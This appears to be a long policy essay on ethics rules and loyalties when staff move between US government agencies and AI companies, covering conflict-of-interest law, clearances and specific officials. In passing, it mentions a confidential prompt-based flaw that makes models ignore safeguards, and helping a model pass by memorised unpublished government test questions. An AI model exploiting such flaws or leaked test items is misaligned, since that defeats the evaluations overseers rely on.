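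Attachments may fade slowly too. Research by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee on SEC staff who came from industry suggests that old professional loyalties weaken only over several years, so the usual one or two years may be too short, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*

Some secrets, such as the identity of a human source, do not lose their value the way contacts do. Even if such secrets lost a tenth of their value each year, two thirds of it would remain after a four-year ban, and a ban long enough to leave only a tenth would take up most of a career. No cooling-off period that recruits would accept can solve this problem, so the promise of secrecy has to protect these secrets instead. A job ban makes sense for secrets only when the new employer is itself the danger. The permanent ban on security work for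 China, Russia and four other governments follows that reasoning.

Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster. An official who tested a company's model for the government knows the weaknesses of a system that the company will probably replace within months. If her knowledge loses three quarters of its value each year, only a tenth of that value would be left after a ban of about 20 months. Some of what she knows lasts longer. If she remembers the unpublished questions that a government team uses to test models, she could help her new employer's model pass until the team replaces them. The team can do that as soon as she leaves, which works faster than any ban.

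The information a company most wants about a coming Pentagon contract, such as the budget and the likely rivals, loses most of its value when the contract is awarded. Banning a former official from advising the company on that contract until the award would cover the main period of risk and leave the official free to do other work in the meantime.

A single cooling-off period for everyone is therefore hard to defend. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), an article on market regulators, argues that limits should depend on the agency a person leaves and the job they take. For people joining AI companies, that could mean about a year for those who know the technical details of current models and two to four years for agency chiefs whose value lies in their contacts.

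## From an AI company into government: shares, recusal and company secrets

When someone leaves an AI company for a government post, the government expects her to set aside the company's interests, and the company expects her to keep its secrets. In many jobs she could easily do both. It is harder in the jobs where her experience is most useful, such as testing or buying AI models.

### Money

The strictest rule is section 208 of the U.S. criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, which Darleen Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate. An official commits a crime if she takes part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that she knows will affect her own finances. Prosecutors need not show that she favoured anyone or made any money. Her spouse's and minor children's interests count as hers, and so do those of any organisation where she still works or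 is negotiating for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful.

A particular matter can involve a named company, but unlike the specific matters in section 207, it can also be a decision aimed at an identifiable group, such as the developers of large AI models. An official who owns Anthropic shares therefore may not help write safety rules for those developers, though she may work on something as broad as corporate tax reform.

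An official may generally take part in a decision about a publicly traded company if she owns $15,000 or less of its stock. This exemption doesn't cover private companies, so owning even one share of a private company can disqualify her.

### The former employer

An official with no shares in her former company may still want her old colleagues to succeed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), section 2635.502, addresses this. According to a guide from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, an official has a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year after leaving it. During that year, she must stay out of any specific matter to which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless an ethics official authorises her to take part. She can lose her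 job for breaking the rule, but doing so is not a crime.

The one-year rule does not cover general policy, so a former OpenAI employee who has sold all her shares may start drafting AI policy on her first day in government.

The Defense Department is stricter. Section 1117 of the defence authorisation act for 2022 bars the department's staff from working on specific matters involving anyone they worked for in the past two years or are seeking a job with, FEDweek reported. An ethics official can make exceptions. Congress later ordered a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses of whether section 1117 and three other ethics rules were making it harder for the department to recruit and keep people.

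### Why unvested shares cause trouble

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An engineer with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years normally gives up $2 million if she leaves for the government after two. That is about ten years' pay at the top of the ordinary civil service scale.

She has three ways to deal with the shares, and each works worse for a private AI company than for a listed one:

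| Choice | With shares in a listed company | With unvested shares in a private AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | She can sell within days | She cannot sell what she does not yet own, and the company may decide when and to whom she can sell the rest |
| Keep the shares and recuse herself | She misses a few decisions | With so few leading AI companies, she may miss most of what the government hired her to do |
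| Get a waiver | Officials can judge the stake from its market price | The price is an estimate, and the stake may multiply in value while she is in office |

The company can remove the first problem by letting her shares vest early, but that amounts to a special payment on leaving. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, such a payment disqualifies an official from matters involving the company for two years if the company decided on it after learning of her government job. The two years start on the day of the payment, so in the regulation's example, a nominee who receives the money a month before taking office must stay out of those matters for the first year and eleven months in office.

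Tax is a further obstacle, because an official who sells her shares may owe a large bill on the gain. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the tax if she moves the money into government bonds or diversified funds. The office's *Certificates of Divestiture for Conflicting Property Held in a Legal Entity* (2025) explains how this works for private sales and for assets inside a holding company. The office's register shows that Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI until 2021, received a certificate in 2024 while working at the Commerce Department, but it does not show what he sold.

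### A Pentagon official's stakes in AI companies

Emil Michael's holdings illustrate all of these issues. Michael, a former Uber executive, became under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in May 2025. In a letter to him that March, Senator Elizabeth Warren had raised concerns about his ties to companies that might seek defence contracts and objected to his past conduct (Warren 2025).

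In his ethics agreement of 20 March 2025 (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), Michael promised to sell dozens of assets within 90 days of his confirmation, including shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. He would lose any unvested shares or options in several start-ups unless the company let them vest before he took office. If a company did, he would avoid specific matters involving it for two years. He kept a stake in the AI chip maker Cerebras because the department judged that he could recuse himself from matters affecting it and still do his job.

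Perplexity, a private AI search company, had the right to buy back his unvested shares for no more than he had paid, but he could keep them if it let the deadline pass. The company could therefore decide, knowing about his new post, whether he kept something valuable. The agreement bars him from matters affecting that stake, but does not add the two-year recusal that would have applied if Perplexity had sped up the vesting.

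The agreement does not name xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although Michael had funds and holding companies through which he could have owned part of it. In July 2025, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won agreements of the same size that summer, so the award alone suggests no favour. On 18 December the ethics office issued Michael a certificate to sell his xAI holdings. Four days later the Pentagon announced another agreement with the company, and he sold his stake for $24 million only after that, according to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*

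He held the stake for at least seven months in a job that gave him great influence over military AI. Section 208 would apply if he took part in the December agreement while he still owned it, but the dates do not show that he did.

The dispute with Anthropic raised the same question. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reported that Michael, a central figure in the decision to blacklist Anthropic, had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor. There is evidence that he had other reasons. According to Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026), emails released by a court show him and Anthropic's chief executive arguing over limits on the use of its models. But under section 208, whatever his motive, he needed to stay out of the decision or get a waiver if excluding Anthropic would directly and predictably have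 raised the value of his stake. No court appears to have decided whether it would have.

### Part-time officials

Some people from AI companies serve the government without leaving their jobs. An agency can appoint them as special government employees, to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 208 still applies to them, but many other rules are looser. They may keep an outside salary, and most disclose their finances confidentially. However, they cannot get a certificate of divestiture, so selling shares costs them more. The ethics office's guide *18 U.S.C. § 208* explains that an agency can also waive section 208 for those on a formal advisory committee when its need for their services outweighs the conflict of interest.

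Army Reserve officers count as special government employees while they are on duty only for training. In June 2025 the Army brought four technology executives into the Reserve as lieutenant colonels, in a new unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named them as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir. They would serve part-time as senior advisers.

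The Army was vague about what the first four executives would do. Its spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the work would concern "broader conceptual things like talent management", and Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025) noted that the Army had not named any projects. A year later, when three more executives joined, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first four with influencing munitions supply chains, plans for autonomous systems and defences against drones. Dan Driscoll, then Army Secretary, swore in the new officers and was at OpenAI five months later.

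Critics, including defence analysts who spoke anonymously to Military.com, worried that the officers had a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports the Army's response. Officers must recuse themselves from anything that affects their finances, file a confidential disclosure and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the officers may not help choose vendors. The Army's chief technology officer said that Sankar could not work on any AI programme while in uniform, but had been useful on recruitment and careers.

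These precautions make it unlikely that an officer could steer a contract to his own company. They are less effective for advice he gives earlier, when the Army is still deciding what it needs. An officer who helps write a strategy for autonomous systems shapes what the Army will buy for years and learns which problems it cannot solve, then returns to a company that might sell the solution. Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers decided what work was allowed, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army gave few details about it.

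David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had a wider role as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served from the start of the administration as a special government employee and stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel gave him a section 208 waiver covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever. By September the White House had waived the restrictions on his AI investments too, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025).

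The case for the crypto waiver is that Sacks had already sold large crypto holdings. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) describes a memo saying that he and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto, at least $85 million of it his own. The law allows a waiver when the remaining stake is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Ethics officials also often waive section 208 for broad policy while keeping the official out of matters that name a company.

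That arrangement suits a minor adviser better than one who leads policy for a whole industry. A decision on chip exports or state AI laws could change the value of every AI company in a venture fund, and the waiver lets Sacks take part in such decisions. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the public could not verify the waiver's claims because Sacks's full financial disclosure was not available. Trump had dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver.

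In September 2025 Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, joined by six colleagues, asked whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. The limit counts days worked, so only his own records could show whether he had. He has since said that he is no longer a special government employee, according to AI Directory.

### What the official still owes the company

Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, which normally last as long as the information stays secret. Trade-secret law also applies and, unlike the government's secrecy agreements, forbids using a secret as well as disclosing it. An official who uses her old company's unpublished research to improve a government test may be breaking that law even if she tells no one about the research.

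The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover passing on a secret because the government would find it useful.

Some AI companies have also tried to stop former staff from criticising them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back vested shares. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause, and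 released them from it unless it was mutual. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

If a future official had signed such a clause, a critical report on a test of OpenAI's model could have put her own shares at risk, giving her a financial interest in the result. Anyone hiring from an AI company should ask to see the severance agreement as well as the list of shares.

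California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. The law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not be protected. It is also unclear how far the law protects someone who has already left.

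The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report serious dangers to the public or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Companies could not make them waive this protection.

### Judging a rival's model

A researcher left Anthropic eight months ago for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She now sits on a panel that will advise federal agencies on whether a Google DeepMind model is safe to use. At Anthropic she learned that a certain kind of hidden instruction made both Anthropic's model and Google's ignore their safeguards. Anthropic has kept the finding confidential.

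1. Her shares come first. If she still owns any part of Anthropic, and agencies are choosing between the two companies, the panel's advice is likely to affect her finances. Section 208 then requires her to step aside, whatever she knows.
2. If she has no shares, the former-employer rule may still apply. Anthropic is not a party to a test of Google's model, so the one-year rule does not exclude her automatically. But anyone would wonder about a recent Anthropic employee judging its competitor, and the regulation tells officials to raise such doubts with an ethics official. Had Anthropic submitted its own model to the same panel, she would need permission to stay.
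3. She may not simply tell the panel. The finding belongs to Anthropic, and a weakness in a model is not in itself a violation of law, so the exception for reporting one does not help her.
4. She may not steer the panel to it either. If she proposes the one test that she knows the model will fail, she is using Anthropic's secret. She may point to published research that describes the same weakness, since a trade secret has to be secret, or support a broad set of tests that her colleagues chose without her.
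5. She cannot stay and say nothing. If she signs a report stating that the panel knows of no serious weakness, she is making a statement to the government that she knows to be false, which is a crime of its own.

She should therefore step aside from the panel even if she owns no shares and the ethics official would have let her stay. Her colleagues can infer very little from her leaving, because she came from a competitor.

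This protects her and Anthropic, but agencies are about to rely on a model with a flaw she could describe in a sentence. She can ask Anthropic for permission to tell the centre, or urge the company to warn Google directly. Anthropic has some reason to agree, since its own model needs the same repair, but it also has some reason to refuse, since the finding gives it an advantage over a competitor.

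If Anthropic refuses but has misled the centre about the flaw, or hidden something that SB 53 required it to report, she could take the secret in confidence to an investigator. Federal law would also protect her from punishment by her own agency if she reported a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but it would not stop Anthropic from suing her. If neither applies, she can tell the centre's lawyers that she has relevant information she is not free to share, without describing it, and they can ask Anthropic.

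## Unwritten loyalties and the power to withdraw a clearance

No law or contract requires a former NSA officer to defend the agency at her new company, or to return an old colleague's call before a customer's. Many would probably do both out of informal loyalty. This loyalty can last for life, and it is hard to detect because other motives produce the same behaviour.

Suppose that an AI company's board is deciding whether an intelligence agency may use a model with fewer restrictions, and a director who once worked at that agency argues in favour. She could have any of these reasons:

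| Reason | What it rests on | What would change her position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A statute or a signed agreement | The end of the duty |
| Financial interest | Pay, shares or contracts that depend on the agency | Losing the stake |
| Honest agreement | Her view of the merits | New evidence; she would also make the same case for another agency with the same need |
| Informal loyalty | Attachment to the agency's people or mission | A falling-out with those people, or a change in what the agency stands for |

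Legal duty is the easiest to rule out, because secrecy agreements forbid disclosures but never require anyone to take an agency's side. Outsiders can seldom tell the other three apart, and the director herself may not be able to either.

### Where the attachment comes from

James Kwak, the law professor who commented on Luechinger and Moser's share-price study, gave a fuller account of this kind of influence in a 2014 book chapter, "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis". He wanted to explain why, before the 2008 crash, American financial regulators had come to see the world much as banks did, even when nobody had offered them anything. He argued that people tend to adopt the views of those they regard as their own kind, look up to or know socially, and he called the result cultural capture. He thought it was strongest on technical questions that the evidence doesn't settle, because people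 then give more weight to who is speaking.

Kwak's regulators moved towards the views of the industry they supervised. A former intelligence officer at an AI company may instead feel drawn back towards the agency she left. Her new colleagues may be drawn the same way, since having seen the secret evidence gives her authority with people who haven't. They would defer to her, for example, on whether a foreign hacking group is as dangerous as the NSA believes. Kwak's account is hard to disprove, though, because a regulator who comes to share the bankers' view may have heard a good argument.

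Research on intelligence officers is thinner, and most of it concerns people still in their jobs. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson described how scientists at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory experienced the clearance investigation as a kind of initiation, which bound them to one another and set them apart from outsiders. Rob Johnston warned in his ethnography of American intelligence analysts, which the CIA published in 2005, that secrecy kept them from drawing on outside knowledge. No published survey appears to measure how attached former officers remain to their agencies. Their public behaviour varies. Victor Marchetti published his book criticising the CIA in 1974. The next year, while Congress was investigating the agency, David Atlee Phillips retired early to found an association of former officers that would defend intelligence work.

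Some sources of loyalty are more practical. A former officer may hope to return under another president. She may need references, and if she applies for a new clearance, investigators will interview people who worked with her. Friends still at the agency can tell her, without disclosing secrets, which problems are worth her company's time. If her job requires a clearance, the government can also end that job by withdrawing it. The caution this creates may look like loyalty, though it comes more from fear than affection.

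### The telephone companies

Enough is now public about the communications companies' long cooperation with the NSA to separate trust from law and money.

In August 1945 the US Army asked three companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to let it copy international telegrams, as they had during the war. The programme, code-named SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA and ran until May 1975. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1976 that in the programme's later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month without warrants.

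The companies knew the legal risk. James Bamford recounts in *The Puzzle Palace* (1982) that their lawyers advised against taking part. When ITT hesitated, he writes, Army officers suggested it would not want to be the only company to refuse. In December 1947 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal assured the executives that the government would protect them from prosecution, but he could speak only for the administration then in office. The companies sought a similar assurance in 1949 and apparently never again, though they supplied telegrams for another 26 years.

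Harry Ingles, the president of RCA Communications, was one of the executives who met Forrestal. He had been the Army's Chief Signal Officer until earlier that year, including when the Army first approached the companies. Money seems to have played almost no part. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated SHAMROCK, later wrote that Louis Tordella, the NSA's longtime deputy director, told him the companies had acted out of patriotism. Tordella was defending old partners, but nobody has found a better explanation for those 26 years, except perhaps that no company wanted to be the first to stop.

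In 1978 Congress tried to replace this trust with written authorization. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and related changes to the wiretap law, a company could safely help with surveillance if it had a court order or a written certification, normally from the Attorney General, that no warrant was needed.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without court orders. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which *The Guardian* published in 2013, records that two companies contacted the agency after the attacks to ask how they could help. The NSA then sent letters saying that the president had authorised the collection and that it was lawful. Other companies the agency approached were more worried about liability.

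This time the NSA was also paying the companies. *The Washington Post*, using documents from Edward Snowden, reported in 2013 that the agency had budgeted $278 million that year to pay companies for access to their networks. That was less than 0.25 per cent of AT&T's revenue alone, so the payments are unlikely to have been a large company's main motive. A large company's other government contracts, however, were worth far more.

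In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Its main witness was Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described a locked room in San Francisco where the company sent copies of internet traffic. Only staff cleared by the NSA could work there. Klein had no clearance or job to lose. That July, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that no sensible company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal. In 2008 Congress granted immunity to companies that had received letters like the NSA's, which did not meet the requirements of the 1978 rules. Walker dismissed the suit in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

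Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed in court papers unsealed in 2007 that the NSA had denied Qwest a large contract because he refused a request he thought illegal. He said the agency made the request at a meeting in February 2001. His lawyer had already said that Nacchio also declined to hand over customers' call records after the September 11 attacks, because the government had no warrant.

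The claim is weak evidence by itself. Nacchio made it while fighting insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him, and he needed secret contracts to explain his optimism about Qwest when he sold his shares. The judge kept the classified evidence from the jury, so nobody has tested the claim in open court.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is a better-documented case of a company losing government business after a refusal. In September 2026 a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security concerns to exclude the company's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Executives at other AI companies now know that they can lose government business by refusing an agency, so their later cooperation will be weaker evidence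 of trust.

### The clearance as a lever

A person who needs a clearance is in much the same position as a company that needs government contracts, but has less money to fight a decision.

An agency that wants to revoke a clearance must normally follow Executive Order 12968 of 1995. It must explain its reasons in writing, consider the holder's reply and allow an appeal to a panel. Officials judge the person against thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign ties, debts and the mishandling of secrets. Even J. Robert Oppenheimer had a hearing that lasted weeks before the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance in 1954, in a case now notorious for unfairness.

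Since January 2025 the White House and the Director of National Intelligence have revoked clearances by publishing lists of names. On his first day back in office, President Trump targeted former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that emails from Hunter Biden's laptop might be part of a Russian operation. Axios counts 51 people and Curlee 50; the order named 49 of the signatories and John Bolton. In March 2025 a presidential memorandum named fifteen more people.

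On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, published a memo revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of conduct such as politicising or leaking intelligence but gave no evidence, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials*. Some had worked on assessments of Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and others had signed a letter supporting the 2019 impeachment inquiry. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had called for the removal of at least one of them and celebrated with the words "MORE SCALPS". Press reports identified another as Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist who had led work on AI at the NSA. An AI company would value his background, but he could not work on its classified contracts without a clearance.

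Officials used clearance reviews as punishment before 2025. Michael Feinberg, a former FBI counterintelligence agent, said on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law site, that late in the Biden administration FBI leaders sometimes opened a separate clearance review when they thought an agent's disciplinary penalty was too light. He added that clearances are especially useful for removing CIA officers, because the agency can't publicly blame a case officer's performance without revealing secret work.

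Mark Zaid is the best-known person on the March 2025 list to have challenged it. He is a lawyer who has held a clearance for more than twenty years and represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He sued on 5 May, and on 23 December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

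The government relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders cannot sensibly second-guess an agency's prediction about whom to trust. Ali accepted that courts may not review an agency's judgement that a particular person is a risk, but said they may review a claim that the government used an unconstitutional method to reach its decision. The agencies had admitted revoking Zaid's clearance without assessing him individually. Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025) reports that Ali found Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. Ali held that Zaid was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech, a denial of due process and interference with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

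The victory is narrow because a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) limits the relief to Zaid's clearance "and no one else's." The reasoning also depends partly on the fact that he is a lawyer with clients. A former analyst at Anthropic who lost her clearance after criticising an agency could not invoke clients' rights, though she could still argue retaliation and perhaps due process.

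A more patient administration could also get around the ruling by following the procedure. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could not hear objections to the reasons for an individual clearance decision, even constitutional ones. If an agency opened a file on the analyst, invited her reply and then found her unreliable, she might never learn whether her criticism was the real reason, and a court would probably not examine the question.

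The government restored Zaid's clearance in January 2026 and appealed. At the argument on 14 May, its lawyer told the judges that courts cannot review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason is race, religion or the holder's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported. The judges had allowed each side twenty minutes but asked questions for more than two hours, according to The Texas Lawbook. They also pressed the government on whether "national interest", the phrase in its orders, means the same as national security, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported. Curlee described the appeal as still pending in late August and noted that the government had reserved the right to revoke Zaid's clearance again on other grounds.

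Zaid had experienced lawyers and a professional reason to fight, but he still could not handle classified cases for about ten months. An engineer at an AI company would probably not sue. Her employer may also give her reason to be cautious, because a company that needs cleared staff to run its models on classified networks will not want her to annoy the people who grant clearances.

### Why dismissed officials stay silent

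Curlee's August 2026 essay, which is both testimony and argument, is the fullest account of how this pressure works. The White House removed her from the National Security Council staff in April 2025. Lawfare, which published the essay, pays her through a fellowship for officials who have lost their posts, and she ends by calling for more such fellowships.

She argues that dismissed officials stay silent because speaking would ruin them, not because they are cowards. Officials who objected to a policy could once say so inside government, leave for a private employer, or speak from a think tank or charity. She thinks the administration has blocked all three routes. The board that hears federal employees' appeals received more than 20,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, about four times its usual number. Withdrawing a clearance closes off most private work in the field. Think tanks depend on donors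 and federal money, and many are shrinking. CIA reviewers cleared her essay, and she says they remove only classified information. She describes an earlier form of censorship, in which authors decide not to write an essay.

She bases her claim that few people speak out on a rough count. On the podcast she said she knew of nobody else who had left the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under pressure since January 2025 and then spoken publicly about it. For the FBI, Feinberg could think of four people besides himself, plus two others who spoke while running for Congress. He also mentioned two overlapping groups who took part in a newspaper history and a video. He estimated that "well into the dozens, if not hundreds" had been forced out or had left early.

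These counts come from two people's memories and lack a baseline. Intelligence officers rarely spoke in public before 2025 either. A fairer test would compare these departures with an earlier wave, such as when the CIA abolished some 800 posts in 1977, but nobody appears to have done this.

Other facts fit parts of her account and not others:

- Curlee applied for probably more than a hundred jobs in nine months and got no interview. Feinberg said that most of the FBI executives he knew who wanted work had found it, through personal contacts. The private sector is therefore open to many former officials, provided they keep quiet.
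- She acknowledges that her own search may have failed for more than one reason. She is transgender, and some of the employers she approached were dropping their diversity programmes.
- The tax authorities have done almost nothing with their new instructions to look for charities that finance political violence, as the essay itself says. The threat has frightened donors, but the third route is narrower rather than closed.
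- Some recourse remains inside government. In July 2026 a split panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let officers dismissed over diversity assignments appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reported.

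Fear doesn't explain all of the silence. Feinberg attributed some of it to the fact that many retired agents have never dealt with the press. Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor, added that they don't always realise which part of what they know would interest the public.

The people who do speak out tend to have the least left to lose, which supports her main point. Curlee said the government had already taken most of what she could have lost. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, openly criticises the administration, and many of its members left government years ago.

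Her argument matters for AI companies because they are among the employers she and Feinberg describe. Feinberg mentioned technology companies with insider-threat programmes as typical destinations for senior FBI people. He said that companies doing business with the government nearly always tell such recruits, openly or by implication, not to discuss their old agency in public. For every person he persuaded to speak, about six refused because of their employer. He was recalling his own conversations, and his sample is unlikely to be representative. But if he is roughly right, we can infer very little about a former official's loyalty from her silence at OpenAI or Anthropic. She may admire her old agency, fear for her clearance or be obeying her new employer.

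### Snowden's objection and Nakasone's remarks

On 14 June 2024, the day after OpenAI announced Paul Nakasone's appointment to its board, Edward Snowden told his followers never to trust the company. He wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint a former NSA director and called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights (Roytburg 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*).

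He offered no evidence about Nakasone himself. The history of SHAMROCK makes the worry reasonable, since a retired general ran one of the companies that handed over telegrams. But the 2008 immunity law also gave the government power to order American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, so the NSA no longer needs a friend on the board to obtain those. A friend would matter more for requests a company can refuse, such as loosening the terms on which an agency uses its models.

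In early March 2026, Nakasone publicly objected to the government's recent decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a position one would hardly have expected from Snowden's theory. OpenAI had just signed an agreement for classified Pentagon systems. At an Aspen Institute conference in California, Nakasone said the label was "just not right" and that the country needed both companies as partners, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk*.

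The remarks are good evidence that he does not simply repeat the government's line. He also took a small risk, because Trump had revoked the clearance of another retired general, Mark Milley, a harsh critic. Speaking out went against a narrow financial interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a rival's exclusion. In the long run, though, OpenAI benefits if the government cannot easily blacklist an American AI company, because OpenAI could be next.

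They reveal much less about Nakasone's loyalty to the NSA, which is different from loyalty to the president. He warned that the designation could undo decades of work to build trust between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and much of that trust benefits the agency he ran. At the same event he asked the public to have "trust in us", and explained that he meant the NSA and the intelligence agencies, which he had left two years earlier. Kwak would see "us" as a sign that he still identified with them. It could equally be habit, since he spent most of his working life in uniform, and he also called for surveillance to obey the Fourth Amendment and for Congress to think harder about overseeing military AI.

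How he acts when the NSA asks OpenAI for something the company is free to refuse would be more telling, especially if he disagreed with the directors who have no intelligence background. OpenAI does not publish its directors' votes, so outsiders have only speeches to go on, and a careful speaker could give the same speeches with almost any private loyalty.

### Watching the company's own staff

Informal loyalty could have more effect in jobs that outsiders can't see. Companies are recruiting former intelligence officers to look for spies and leakers among their employees, and these investigators learn things their old agencies would like to know.

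Suppose a former FBI agent now investigates staff at an AI company, and finds that a foreign-born researcher has been writing to a cousin at a Chinese state institute. The messages might be harmless. Her duties depend on facts that have nothing to do with how worried she is:

1. As an employee, she owes her findings to the company, which decides what to do next.
2. If the researcher holds a clearance through the company, federal rules for cleared contractors require the company to report information suggesting that he may be a risk. The report goes to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees them.
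3. If she holds a clearance herself, she may also have a personal duty to report certain conduct by other clearance holders.
4. If the researcher has no clearance, neither she nor the company generally has to tell the government anything. The company may still choose to call the FBI, and it would have good reason to if it found that he was stealing its research.

In the fourth case she may feel bound to report him anyway. She spent twenty years learning that small signs matter, so reporting him would feel like doing her job, and a former partner at the Bureau would take her call. If she calls that partner privately, a researcher who has done nothing wrong may end up in a government file without anyone at the company deciding to report him. She might also breach her duty of confidentiality to the company.

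Who requests a search also matters. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but not those a company makes for its own purposes, so OpenAI's security team needed no warrant to open researchers' phones in its leak inquiry, though other laws may apply. If an FBI agent asked a former colleague on a company's security team to search a researcher's phone, a court could treat the colleague as acting for the government. A favour between friends leaves no written request, so the researcher would have trouble proving that the agent had asked.

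She could also bring her old agency's idea of disloyalty to the company. Counterintelligence officers learn to treat an unauthorised disclosure as a betrayal. At an AI company in California, an employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general may be legally protected, and an investigator who treats him as a leaker could cause the company to break the law. Colleagues who regard her as the expert may not correct her.

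There is no public evidence that a former officer at an AI company has informally passed information about staff to an agency, though such a case would be unlikely to surface. The present climate may discourage this kind of sharing. According to Curlee, Feinberg resigned from the FBI after its deputy director threatened him with demotion and a polygraph test over a friendship with a man on an enemies list. Serving agents who saw that happen have reason to be careful about taking calls from former colleagues whom the administration dislikes.

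## Disclosure, waivers and walls: ways to manage what remains

An AI company cannot order a former official to stop feeling loyal to her old agency, and the law stops restricting most of her contacts after a year or two. Companies and agencies can still limit the damage. They can put ethics advice in writing, publish who has moved where, keep people away from certain files, ask directors to step aside and watch for leaks. The tools differ a good deal in which harm they reduce:

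| Tool | Leaks | Bought influence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ethics opinion | Little effect | Prevents honest mistakes | May worsen it, if the advice is overcautious |
| Public register of moves | None, and it may show foreign spies whom to approach | Helps outsiders spot favours afterwards | Slight help, since journalists learn whom to ask |
| Information barrier | Some help | Good for a particular contract | None |
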